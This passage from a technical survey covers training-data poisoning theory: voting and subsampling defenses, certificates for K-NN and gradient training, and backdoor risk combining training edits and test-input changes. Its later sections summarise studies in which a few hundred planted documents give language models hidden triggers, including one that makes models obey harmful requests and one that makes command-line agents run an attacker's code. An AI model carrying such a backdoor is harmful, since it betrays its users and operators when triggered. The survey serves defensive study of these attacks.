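Suppose there are m = 1,000,000 training examples and the attacker may replace b = 100 of them. The learner can pick k = √(m/b) = 100 examples at random and ignore the rest. Its sample then includes a replaced example with probability at most kb/m, or 1%, so the attack raises the expected loss on any target by at most 0.01. As m grows with b fixed, k also grows and the hypothesis becomes more accurate. The bound on the chance of picking a replaced example, which equals √(b/m), shrinks to zero.

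This works only against the weak attacker, who edits the data before the learner draws its seed. An attacker who knows the seed also knows which 100 examples the learner will pick, and can replace all of them.

### Training on separate parts and voting

The learner has to use all the data to withstand an attacker who knows the seed. Gao and colleagues adapted a practical defense by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi. The learner divides the training set into t = √(bm) parts, trains one classifier on each part, and outputs the label most classifiers predict. In the example, this gives 10,000 parts of 100 examples each. The attacker's 100 replacements affect at most 100 parts, so they change at most 1% of the votes.

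Suppose a classifier trained on 100 honest examples gets 5% of inputs wrong on average. The average share of wrong votes is then also 5%, so the wrong votes can reach 49% on at most 5/49, or about 10%, of inputs. On all other inputs, an extra 1% of wrong votes is too little to change the outcome. The targeted poisoning risk is therefore at most about 10%, even if the attacker knows everything about the learner.

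The general proof has the same steps. If a classifier trained on one part has a risk of at most ε′ with probability 1 − δ′, then with high probability at most a share 2δ′ of the classifiers miss that standard. Gao and colleagues show that the targeted poisoning risk is then at most

3(2δ′ + √(b/m) + ε′).

All three terms shrink to zero as m grows if b grows more slowly than m. The size of the majority also gives a certificate for each prediction. The drawback is that the learner is improper.

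If each part is a block of consecutive examples, this defense fails against an attacker who can reorder the data. The attacker could move all the spam into the first few blocks, and most of the classifiers would train only on legitimate mail and never learn to block anything. Gao and colleagues therefore assign examples to parts with a hash function, which computes a random-looking part number from each example's content. An example then goes to the same part regardless of its position in the training set. As in bagging with a hash, one replacement can affect two parts, so the attacker in the spam scenario can affect up to 2% of them.

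Hashing each example by itself would send every copy of a common email to the same part, so the parts would be uneven and no longer independent samples of the distribution. The learner avoids this by hashing each example together with a count of the identical examples before it, which usually sends copies to different parts. Some parts still end up with very few examples, so Gao and colleagues use four times as many parts as before and discard any with less than a sixth of the average number of examples.

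### A constant share of edits

Gao and colleagues use two circles to show why the edited share of the training set has to shrink. Half of the inputs lie on a horizontal circle at height 1 and are labeled +1. The other half lie on a matching circle at height −1 and are labeled −1. The hypotheses are half-spaces bounded by planes through the origin, which is midway between the circles. The horizontal plane makes no errors.

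The attacker wants the learner to mislabel a point x on the upper circle, and may flip up to 3% of the training labels. They choose an arc around x that contains 1% of the distribution, and the arc directly opposite it through the origin, on the lower circle. Then they flip every training label in both arcs, about 2% of all labels. A tilted plane through the origin cuts off exactly these two arcs, so it fits the edited data perfectly.

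The edited training set therefore looks just like an unedited one drawn with the tilted plane as the true boundary. A PAC learner must be accurate in that case too, so it gives x the wrong label. An improper learner might avoid this by making an exception for the middle of the arc, so the attacker places the arc at random, with x equally likely to be anywhere in it. If the learner errs on only 0.01% of the distribution when the tilted plane is the true boundary, its exceptions cover at most 1% of the arc, and it mislabels x with probability at least 99%.

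The same attack works for every x and for any constant share of the training set that the attacker can edit. A PAC learner makes fewer errors with more data, so the attack becomes more reliable.

A non-targeted attacker gains little from the same edits. After training on the edited data, the learner is wrong only on the two arcs, which make up 2% of inputs. Bshouty and colleagues' result for nasty noise shows that a learner can keep the overall error to about 2b/m. If the attacker can edit one example in a thousand, that error is about 0.2%, whereas a PAC learner's targeted risk on the two circles can be close to 100%.

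### Half-spaces on a sphere

The two circles are an unusual distribution because, for any x, some plane mislabels x and still agrees with the true boundary on nearly all inputs. If the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere, such a plane exists only when x is near the true boundary. When x is at an angle θ from that boundary, any half-space through the center that mislabels x disagrees with the true one on at least θ/π of the sphere. To make a learner that minimizes training errors choose such a half-space, the attacker has to replace about half of the examples in the region where the two disagree, or θ/(2π) of the training set.

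In three dimensions, an attacker who replaces 1% of a large training set can change predictions only within 0.063 radians of the boundary, a region that contains about 6% of inputs. The learner is deterministic and proper, and does not require voting.

In high dimensions, nearly every input is close to the boundary. In d dimensions, the typical angle between an input and the boundary is about 1/√d, so the share of label edits that the learner can withstand also shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With 10,000 dimensions, practically every input lies within 0.063 radians of the boundary. For an input x at angle θ from the boundary, Gao and colleagues' attack rotates the boundary by 2θ, which puts x in the middle of the flipped region. This requires changing a share 2θ/π of the labels, four times the minimum. By changing 1% of the labels, the attack succeeds on about 88% of inputs in 10,000 dimensions.

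Their theorems show that, for large enough training sets of m examples in d dimensions, at least about 99% of predictions remain correct when an attacker replaces m/(502√d) examples, while an attacker who flips 20m/√d labels can defeat any proper PAC learner on at least 99% of inputs. With 10,000 dimensions, these budgets are 0.002% and 20% of the data. The proofs therefore establish that the critical share of the data scales as 1/√d, but they determine its value only roughly.

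### Giving up vanishing error

The two-circle attack relies on the learner becoming ever more accurate as m grows. Hanneke and colleagues studied learners whose accuracy does not keep improving in this way. Let η = b/m be the share of examples that the attacker can replace, and let d be the VC dimension of the class. They prove that the best achievable error in the realizable case is proportional to ηd, as long as ηd is small.

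Their learner also divides the data and votes, but each part has about 1/(7η) examples however large the training set is, so the attacker can never reach more than about one part in seven. On the two circles, most of the classifiers are therefore trained without any flipped labels.

Larger parts produce more accurate classifiers but fewer of them, so the attacker controls a larger share of the vote. To train each classifier, Hanneke and colleagues use the one-inclusion graph algorithm, an improper learner whose expected error after k honest examples is at most d/(k + 1). The table applies the earlier voting argument to this learner, with a million examples, 100 replacements and a VC dimension of d = 5, as in the toy spam filter's class.

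| Examples per part | Parts | Share the attacker can reach | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 2,500 | 400 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 200 | 50% | None |

These are averages over both training sets and test examples. Hanneke and colleagues' general bound is 42ηd, or 2.1% here. They did not try to find the best constant.

The lower bound shows why the VC dimension matters. It uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Of these, d − 1 are rare, with probability η/2 each, and the last has the remaining probability. With a million examples and a budget of 100, each rare input appears about 50 times in the training set, so an attacker who knows which rare input is the target can usually overwrite all of its labels. The other inputs give no information about its true label, so the learner has to guess. A non-targeted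 attacker could do this to only about two rare inputs at once, so the damage would not grow with d.

The proved lower bound is ηd/32, and the upper bound is 42ηd, more than a thousand times larger. The error therefore scales with ηd, but the bounds give only a rough estimate of its size for a particular budget.

### Why the √m attacks still work

Mahloujifar and colleagues' concentration theorem shows that about √m replacements can make a rare failure almost certain. Yet partition-and-vote withstands any budget that grows more slowly than m, including √m. The two results are compatible because the attacker's budget in the theorem also grows as the failure becomes rarer, and voting can make failure extremely rare.

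Suppose each of the 10,000 classifiers has a 5% chance of mislabeling x. Without an attack, about 500 are usually wrong, and the vote fails only if at least 5,000 are. The probability of this is below 10^−3600. At that probability, the theorem guarantees success only with an average budget of about 64,000 replacements. The attacker has to change about 4,500 votes, which takes at least that many replacements, so 100 are far too few.

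Inputs on which the vote is close remain vulnerable. If each classifier has a 49.5% chance of mislabeling x, about 4,950 votes are already wrong, and changing another 50 may be enough to flip the majority. But such inputs must be uncommon if the classifiers err on only 5% of inputs on average, so the √m attack can succeed on them without raising the targeted risk very much.

### When no hypothesis is perfect

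In the agnostic case, even the best hypothesis makes errors. The simplest example has a single input whose label is a coin toss, equal to 1 with probability p. The learner sees m tosses and has to predict the next. If it knew p, its error would be the smaller of p and 1 − p.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that deterministic learners can do very badly at this. A sensible learner predicts 0 if every training toss was 0, and 1 if every training toss was 1. Its probability of predicting 1 varies continuously with p, so for some coin that probability is exactly one half. Half of that coin's training sets then lead to each prediction. By concentration of measure, slightly more than √m edits can turn almost any training set into one that leads to the other prediction. The attacker sees the target toss, so they can nearly always force the wrong answer.

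For example, suppose a learner predicts whichever result was more common in a million tosses of a fair coin. An attacker who can change 1,500 tosses, or 0.15%, can make the learner wrong about 99.9% of the time. Always predicting 0 would be wrong only half the time. The majority rule is this fragile only when the coin is nearly fair. For a coin with p = 0.3, the attacker would have to change about 20% of the tosses.

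Therefore, no deterministic learner can guarantee an error close to OPT, the error of the best hypothesis. In the worst case, its error is at least about 2 · OPT. Hanneke and colleagues also built a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times OPT plus a term proportional to ηd.

Chornomaz and colleagues (2025) showed that randomized learners avoid this multiple. Their result depends on the order of events:

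1. The attacker, who knows the learning algorithm, chooses the distribution.
2. The training set and the target example come independently from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the whole training set and the target, including its label, and edits up to a share η of the training set.
4. The learner trains on the edited set.

The best achievable excess error (error above OPT) is then √(dη), up to constant and logarithmic factors. This holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random seed before editing the data, because the attacker must still choose the distribution before the learner draws the seed.

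The coin shows why that helps. Suppose the learner predicts 1 if the share of ones is above a threshold, which it draws at random between 45% and 55%. If the coin is fair and the attacker can change 0.15% of the tosses, the attacker can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one only if the threshold is within 0.15 percentage points of the observed share, on the side the attacker needs. This has a 1.5% chance of happening, so the error rises from 50% to 51.5%, even though the attacker knows the threshold. However, the random threshold sometimes leads the learner to make the worse prediction for slightly biased coins, which raises the error by at most 1.25 percentage points. A wider range of thresholds would make attacks less effective but would increase the error from these mistakes. The best compromise makes both increases in error proportional to √η.

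With d coins instead of one, the attacker can make all the edits to the tosses of the target coin, which make up only about 1/d of the data. The edited share of those tosses is then dη, which gives the rate √(dη).

For a finite class, Chornomaz and colleagues' learner picks each hypothesis with probability proportional to e^(−λ · training error), where λ = √(ln|H|/η), so hypotheses with fewer errors are more likely. Editing a share η of the data changes each training error by at most η, so it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by at most e^(2λη). For the 32 conjunctions and η = 0.01%, each probability changes by less than 4%. The proof limits the excess error to about 10% with a million examples.

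For an infinite class, the learner first draws a small random sample and keeps one hypothesis for each way the class can label it. The sample has roughly √(d/η) examples, few enough that it rarely includes an edited one. The proved constants are again loose. With d = 5 and η = 0.01%, the upper bound exceeds 100%, while the lower bound is 0.06%.

Collecting more data does not remove the excess error if the attacker can still edit the same share of the training set. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that, for every learner, there is a fixed distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many training-set sizes.

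### Unlimited correct examples

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who can add any number of correctly labeled examples but cannot change existing ones. In the realizable case, the attacker cannot greatly raise the overall error of a learner that fits all its examples, because the original examples are still in the training set. The attacker can still cause an error on a chosen input.

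In one example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a hypothesis labels one interval positive and everything else negative. Suppose the true label is always negative, and the learner returns the longest interval that contains no negative example. To make it mislabel x, the attacker adds negative examples everywhere except in the gap around x, until that gap is the longest. This works for every x outside the training set, so the targeted risk is 100% if no single number has positive probability, even though the ordinary error is small.

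An attacker who can only add correctly labeled examples cannot cause new errors in a learner that returns the shortest interval containing all the positive examples. The learner's interval always lies inside the true one, and the added examples can only extend it toward the true endpoints. The same is true of Find-S, and of similar learners for any class in which the intersection of two hypotheses is also a hypothesis.

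For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, Blum and colleagues prove that no learner can keep the targeted risk low for all distributions, however much unpoisoned data it has. Learning becomes possible if the two classes are separated by a margin of size γ, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension n. Their general algorithm needs on the order of n(2/γ)^n · ln(2/γ) examples. With ten dimensions and γ = 0.1, the factor (2/γ)^n alone is about 10^13.

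Limiting the attacker to t additions helps far more. Every class of VC dimension d is then learnable to a targeted risk of ε with about dt/ε honest examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With m honest examples, the risk is about dt/m, the same rate that Hanneke and colleagues found for replacements with arbitrary labels. Blum and colleagues show that some classes require this many examples, so restricting the attacker to correct labels does not improve the general rate.

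The choice of learner still matters. A support vector machine, which picks the linear boundary with the widest margin, can need exponentially many examples to withstand a single addition, even when the margin is large.

### Do robust learners have to be improper?

The partition-and-vote learners are improper, and Gao and colleagues point out a parallel with test-time attacks. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that every class of finite VC dimension has an improper learner that can withstand altered inputs, whatever set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. They use the corrupted-instance condition. The number of examples needed is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. They also found a class of VC dimension 1 for which no proper learner works, even when some hypothesis in the class has zero adversarial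 risk.

In this construction, every hypothesis labels a set of widely separated points positive. But each hypothesis labels its own selection of nearby points negative, and an attacker can move an input to one of these. The training examples fit all the hypotheses equally well, so the learner cannot tell from them which hypothesis is safe around points it has not seen. For any number of examples, some class of this kind gives every proper learner an adversarial risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A rule that labels everything positive would be safe, but a proper learner cannot choose it because it is not in the class.

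The case for improper learning is weaker under poisoning. A proper learner stays proper when trained on a small random sample, and this subsampling is enough against attackers who do not know the seed, as long as b grows more slowly than m.

Proper learners can work for some classes even against attackers who know the seed. Hanneke and colleagues built one for half-spaces that replaces the vote with a single half-space. They use the fact that some half-space agrees with the majority on every input where fewer than 1/d of the voters dissent. The vote therefore has to be much more one-sided than a bare majority, which requires more parts with fewer examples in each. The bound on the error rises from 42ηd to 20ηd³. With d = 5 and η = 0.01%, the bound is 25% instead of 2.1%. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a proper learner could do better.

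## How are poisoning risk and robustness measured and certified?

The bounds for whole hypothesis classes can differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so they are too loose to determine how many training-set edits a particular classifier withstands. Analyzing its specific learner and training set often gives a much more precise answer, and for one simple learner it gives the exact number.

### Counting neighbors

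K nearest neighbors (K-NN) stores the whole training set and labels an input by a vote among the K closest training examples. Replacing one training example changes at most one of the K voters. At worst, the correct label loses a vote and a wrong label gains it, which narrows the margin between them by two. Gao and colleagues prove that the robustness of a correctly classified example under replacement is therefore

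Rob = ⌈margin / 2⌉,

where the margin is the number of votes for the correct label minus the number for the most popular wrong label, and the brackets mean rounding up.

If five neighbors vote 4 to 1 for the correct label, the margin is 3 and the robustness is 2, because one replacement makes the vote 3 to 2 and a second makes it 2 to 3. The formula counts a tie as a success for the attacker, so if ten neighbors vote 6 to 4, the robustness is 1, because one replacement makes the vote 5 to 5.

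The share of test examples with robustness at most b is then the exact poisoning risk on the test set, and calculating it doesn't require running an attack. Gao and colleagues calculated robustness this way for MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Average robustness to replacements grew almost linearly with K, while accuracy without an attack fell slightly. With a large K, about 80% of the test digits stayed correct against an attacker who could make 100 replacements for each digit. A digit needs a margin of at least 201 votes to withstand 100 replacements, so K must be above 200.

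Deleting examples was a much weaker attack. When the attacker deletes a neighbor, the next closest training image takes its place, and it usually shows the same digit.

### Attacks on other learners

Neural networks have no such formula, so Gao and colleagues attacked them with a heuristic. For each test image, they added b copies to the training set, labeled with the class the classifier ranked second, and retrained. They compared K-NN with logistic regression, a two-layer network, a small convolutional network and AlexNet, a larger one. The neural networks were very accurate without poisoning but more vulnerable to it than K-NN with a large K, which was somewhat less accurate without poisoning. Gao and colleagues suggest that an attacker can more easily cause an error on a single input when the model fits its training data closely.

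A heuristic attack may miss the worst training set, so it gives only a lower bound on risk, as with test-time attacks. Against K-NN, this attack is close to the best possible use of b additions, because no neighbor can be closer to an image than a copy of that image. A better attack could therefore hurt the neural networks more but K-NN only slightly more, so the finding that the networks are less robust than K-NN is fairly reliable.

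In another, less conclusive experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a two-layer network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and with a penalty on large weights. Both changes improved accuracy without an attack but reduced it under attack. Every risk measured in this experiment is only a lower bound, so a different attack could reverse the ranking of the networks by risk.

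### What a certificate guarantees

Gao and colleagues define a certifying predictor, which returns a label and a number called the certificate. Certified correctness at b is the share of test examples that the predictor labels correctly with a certificate of at least b.

Like most certificates, this one uses the prediction-change condition, so a filter can have a large certificate for an email that it wrongly lets through. Gao and colleagues considered requiring the certificate to hold only for correct predictions. They rejected this partly because a learner already known to withstand b edits could then attach b to every prediction. Learners also seldom have a way to identify their correct predictions, and the known methods already certify both correct and incorrect ones.

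Gao and colleagues define b in two ways that differ by one edit. In words, a certificate of b means that an attack with budget b does not change the prediction. The formula requires only that the robustness, which is the smallest budget that succeeds, be at least b. If the robustness is exactly b, the formula holds but an attacker with budget b can change the prediction. The formula therefore guarantees safety only against up to b − 1 edits, and their proof for voting learners uses it that way. For the neighbors who vote 4 to 1, the formula allows a certificate of 2, although only one replacement is harmless. The difference hardly matters at 100 edits, but a certificate of 1 guarantees only that the prediction stays the same when nothing is edited.

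Attacks give a lower bound on the true risk, and certificates give an upper bound. For example, if an attack with 10 edits per target reduces accuracy to 78%, and certified correctness at 11 edits is 70%, then the targeted poisoning risk at a budget of 10 edits is between 22% and 30%.

### Certificates from votes

Counting votes gives a certificate for learners that train many classifiers on separate parts of the data. If v of the t classifiers vote for the winning label, Gao and colleagues' certificate is v − t/2. With 10,000 classifiers and 9,500 votes for "spam", the certificate is 4,500, because "spam" keeps more than half of the votes if fewer than 4,500 change. With five classifiers voting 4 to 1, it is 1.5, so changing one vote can't change the prediction but changing two might, as with K-NN.

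This formula does not account for how the losing votes are divided. If 60 of 100 classifiers vote for one digit and no other digit gets more than 15 votes, the certificate is only 10. A learner that returns the most popular label would return the same label until 23 votes had moved to the runner-up.

Levine and Feizi's original defense, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA, 2021), guards against added and removed examples, each of which changes at most one vote. If a hash assigns examples to parts, replacing an example can change two votes, because the new example may join a different part. A lead that survives any number of changed votes below 4,500 is then guaranteed to survive only if there are fewer than 2,250 replacements.

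Gao and colleagues' proof assumes that each replacement affects only one part of the training set. This is true when the parts are fixed blocks, but when a hash assigns the examples, a replacement can affect two parts. Correcting for this halves the certificate. Their theorem still holds, because doubling a budget that grows more slowly than the training set does not change that slower growth. Flipping a label can also move an example to another part if the hash includes the label. If the hash uses only the input, the example stays in its part, so the flip changes at most one vote.

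A vote certificate is valid for every training set, but some other certificates depend on assumptions about the data. Gao and colleagues calculate a certificate for half-spaces on a sphere from the angle between the input and the learned boundary. This certificate holds only if the inputs are uniformly distributed and the training set is representative of them.

In 2020, Elan Rosenfeld and others produced the first certificates for individual predictions under poisoning by applying randomized smoothing to training labels. Their method outputs the prediction that would be most common if the labels were repeatedly flipped at random and the model retrained each time. A few deliberate flips barely change the probabilities of the noisy training sets, so they cannot overturn a large majority. The method covers only label flips and linear models.

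### Bounding the training process

Voting and smoothing both require a special learner. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, certify ordinary training by gradient descent instead. For each parameter of a model, they calculate an interval that contains every value the parameter could take after any allowed edits to the data. The basic version has four steps:

1. Before training, each interval contains only the parameter's initial value.
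2. For each batch of examples, bound the gradient that every example could produce with any parameters in the current intervals.
3. Add the largest effect that n edited examples in the batch could have, and update both ends of each interval.
4. After the last batch, bound the model's scores for a test input. If the lowest possible score for the predicted label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no allowed edit can change the prediction.

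For example, suppose a parameter starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the training algorithm limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1. A clean batch of 100 examples has an average gradient of −0.5, which moves the parameter to 0.05. Replacing two examples can change the average by at most 0.04, so the parameter ends up between 0.046 and 0.054. In the next batch, even the clean examples' gradients are uncertain because they depend on the parameter, and the interval usually widens again.

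The intervals are often wider than necessary because the calculation allows a different worst-case set of edited examples for every parameter, while a real attacker has to choose one set. Larger networks and higher learning rates widen the intervals, while larger batches narrow them because n edited examples make up a smaller share of each batch.

The guarantee assumes fixed initial parameters, training settings and order of examples, so a model retrained with another seed needs a new certificate. This setting corresponds to Gao and colleagues' attacker who knows the random seed, except that here the attacker cannot reorder the data. Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction "certified stable" if no allowed edit can change it and "certified correct" if it is also right.

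They consider attackers who delete examples, replace them with arbitrary ones, or alter up to n examples by a limited amount. Their main poisoning experiments use limited changes.

| Task | Part of the model that trains | Allowed edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | Network with one hidden layer of 50 units | Limited changes to as many as 10,000 examples | Informative limit on the squared error |
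| Recognizing MNIST digits | Model using 32 features per image | Label flips | Certificates within seconds, but weaker than DPA's |
| Finding abnormal retinal scans | Last layer of a small convolutional network | Changes to pixels, labels or both | Useful up to about 600 false labels per batch of 6,000 |
| Predicting steering angles | Last layers of a larger convolutional network | Limited changes to the recorded angles | Limit on the squared error that loosens as the changes grow |

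The electricity result shows why the number of edits means little without their size. The guarantee covers an attacker who can slightly alter all 10,000 examples in the dataset, but it would not cover an attacker who can replace a few examples with arbitrary data.

On MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues compared their certificates with published results for label flips. DPA gave stronger guarantees at every budget tested, but it used 3,000 models, which took about 20 hours to train. Their interval method beat smoothing when the attacker could flip only a few labels. It gives loose bounds for problems with many classes, so Sosnin and colleagues first reduced each image to 32 features. This reduction does not weaken the guarantee, because the attacker can change only the labels.

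The retinal-scan network had already learned from three classes. Its last layer then trained on batches of 6,000 images, half of them from a new, possibly poisoned class. If the attacker could mislabel about 600 images per batch, or 20% of those from the new class, the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before this extra training. If the attacker could mislabel more than that, the certificate cannot show that using the new data was worth the risk.

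Sosnin and colleagues measured how loose the intervals are on a problem with 128 training points and a model with ten parameters. Because the attacker could flip only one label, the researchers could also retrain the model for every possible attack. They compared the intervals with slower methods that describe training as a system of equations and inequalities.

| Method | Total width of the ten intervals | Time |
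|---|---|---|
| Intervals, one batch at a time | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation, whole training run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact equations, one batch at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact equations, whole training run | 15.3 | 3,240 seconds |

The intervals in the last row were as narrow as possible, since actual label flips reached their ends. Using exact equations for one batch at a time made the intervals 13 times as wide. Between batches, that method keeps only a separate range for each parameter and loses information about which values can occur together.

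### Finding the worst attack exactly

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) added the test set to these equations. Mixed-integer programming finds the best solution to a system of constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each training example has one such variable, which indicates whether the attacker edits it. The constraints reproduce every step of training and the final model's predictions, and the solver looks for the edits that cause the most test errors.

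Each solution the solver finds is a real poisoned training set, so the damage it causes is a lower bound on the worst possible damage. The solver also proves upper bounds, which certify that no attack can do more damage. When the two bounds meet, the worst-case damage is known exactly. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper bound is still valid.

Exact answers were possible only for very small problems. All the models were single linear layers with at most ten input features, and the solver had one hour per problem. The training sets contained 80 flowers from the Iris dataset, 320 diabetes patients, and 100 points arranged in two interlocking half-moons. For label flips on the half-moons, the solver proved which attack was worst only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100. Sosnin and colleagues report that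 even on these small problems, existing methods based on looser bounds could not certify any test accuracy.

The two approaches can bound different kinds of risk. The exact method looks for one poisoned training set that causes the most errors across the test set, so it calculates the non-targeted poisoning risk on those test examples. Run on a single test example, the same program would give the targeted poisoning loss for that example. The interval method certifies predictions one at a time, so the share it fails to certify as correct is an upper bound on the targeted risk. It is also an upper bound on the non-targeted risk, which is never larger than the targeted risk.

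### Should the budget be a number or a percentage?

Certificates usually count edits to the training set, while many papers on attacks report the poisoned share of the data. Which unit is more informative depends partly on the learner. With K-NN and a fixed K, the robustness of an input cannot exceed K/2, rounded up, however large the training set is. If K grows in proportion to the training set, an attacker may need to replace a constant share of the data.

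For large language models, researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter in the main runs.

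Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. To measure success, Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the model's output is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 for every model size.

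Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the percentage of poisoned tokens, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model. An attacker who controlled 0.1% of that model's training text would control about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Model size and the amount of honest text increased together in the main comparison, so a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples could have offset the dilution of the poisoned ones. Two other experiments make this an unlikely explanation for the whole result. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing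 the honest data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Factors other than the number of documents also affected the attack. In another experiment, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, perhaps because it requires a certain number of separate training updates on them. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack.

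These experiments measure the success of one attack design. The attacker adds documents without knowing the random seed or the later prompt, and the same documents must work for every prompt with the trigger. If the rise in perplexity is the loss, its average over triggered prompts is a lower bound on the non-targeted poisoning risk for such prompts, and therefore on the targeted risk. With a threshold τ of 50, the results show that 250 added documents are enough, but they do not rule out that another attack would succeed with 100.

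The finding is compatible with the theorem that some learner can withstand any poisoning budget that grows more slowly than the training set. The theorem concerns learners designed to withstand poisoning, unlike ordinary language-model training. It also limits only the average risk over natural inputs, which may almost never contain the trigger. A vote certificate would still apply to a triggered prompt, since 250 added documents can affect at most 250 parts of the data. But each voter would be a language model trained on only a small part of the text.

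A rare trigger also helps explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training set. If honest documents never contain the trigger, adding more of them provides no direct evidence against what the attacker wants the model to learn. The percentage can matter more when the input is common. Suppose a filter labels an email by the majority label of its identical copies in the training set, and these copies make up 0.1% of the data. The attacker then has to flip half of their labels, or 0.05% of the data, however large the training set is.

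Percentages also suit measurements of damage to a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text after a share ε of the training tokens was corrupted. The rise was approximately Cε^a, where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. This measure is non-targeted and involves no trigger, and the poisoned shares were larger than in studies of triggers.

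Later work on attacks with a specific aim has mostly reported percentages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes text planted in public discussions to make models favor one entity over another. In a 65-million-parameter model, the preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, by 9.5 points at 0.01%, and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. The effect grows gradually, with no obvious minimum number of poisoned documents, so any such minimum would depend on the chosen threshold τ.

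Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted text that made command-line agents run an attacker's code when a trigger appeared. Larger models were more vulnerable when all models were trained on the same amount of text with the same percentage poisoned. Because the number of poisoned tokens was also the same, this comparison cannot separate the effects of number and percentage. It does show that neither is enough to predict an attack's success without the model's size.

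## What if the attacker changes both the training set and the test input?

In a backdoor attack, the attacker edits the training data so that the classifier will fail on inputs containing a trigger, and later adds the trigger to an input. The attacks on language models in which planted documents taught a model to react to a phrase are examples. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) describes a similar attack on a spam filter. The attacker adds a special character to ordinary spam, labels it "not spam" and gets it into the training set. Spam with that character then gets through, but the filter handles other mail normally, so its owner is unlikely to notice.

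### A risk with two budgets

Let a be the number of training examples the attacker may edit, and b the distance they may move the test input. With the 0-1 loss ℓ, the combined risk is

Risk_(a,b)(S, σ) = E[sup ℓ(L_σ(S′), (x′, c(x′)))], with x drawn from D,

where the supremum covers every training set S′ within a edits of S and every input x′ within distance b of x. If b is 0, this is the targeted poisoning risk. If a is 0, it is the adversarial risk of the original hypothesis, provided that the attacker can't reorder the training examples for free. If both are 0, it is the ordinary risk.

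The combined risk can be high when one or both of the separate risks are low. Suppose, as before, that the only spam examples are 11000 and 11111, from which Find-S learns the true rule. Now consider the spam email 11111:

- Changing only the email can't cause an error, because the filter makes none.
- Editing only the training set can't cause one either, because Find-S always blocks an email that has every feature.
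- An attacker who can do both deletes 11000 from the training set, and Find-S then requires all five features. The attacker removes the attachment from the email and sends 11110, which is still spam, and the filter lets it through.

The email has infinite robustness to each attack alone, but the two attacks together succeed with one deletion and one flipped bit. The table gives the risk over all 32 emails.

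| Bits the attacker may flip | No deletions | One deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 21.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 68.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |

The deletion creates an error region of seven strings, and the flipped bits bring other emails into it.

When the attacker has one budget for training edits and another for flipping bits of the test input, a single number can't describe an input's robustness. A model might fail on the same input after either three training edits or one training edit and two flipped bits. To average such results, an evaluator would have to decide how many flipped bits count as much as one training edit.

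### The true label can change again

A trigger changes the input and sometimes its true label, so all three success conditions can differ again. With one flipped bit and no deletions, this filter's error-region risk is 0%, but its risk is 75% under the other two conditions, where a correct change of answer counts as a failure. Adding one deletion raises the error-region risk to 68.8% and leaves the risk under the other two at 75%.

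Manoj and Blum avoid the problem by considering only triggers that don't change the true label of natural inputs. A limit on distance would not ensure this. For example, *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that adding a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1 should change the model's answer.

### One trigger for every input, or a new one for each

The combined risk assumes that the attacker chooses both the training set and the altered input after seeing x. A real backdoor attacker usually has to poison the data before seeing x, and may have only one trigger. Each restriction moves a supremum outside the average, which can lower the risk but never raise it. The table shows the effect for the filter above, with one deletion and one changed bit. A fixed trigger t sets one particular bit to the same value in every email.

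| What the attacker chooses | Risk | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| A training set and a change for each input | E[sup over S′ and x′ of ℓ] | 68.8% |
| One training set, then a change for each input | sup over S′ of E[sup over x′ of ℓ] | 68.8% |
| One training set and one trigger | sup over S′ and t of E[ℓ at t(x)] | 43.8% |
| The same, but the trigger must preserve true labels | As above, with fewer triggers t | 25% |

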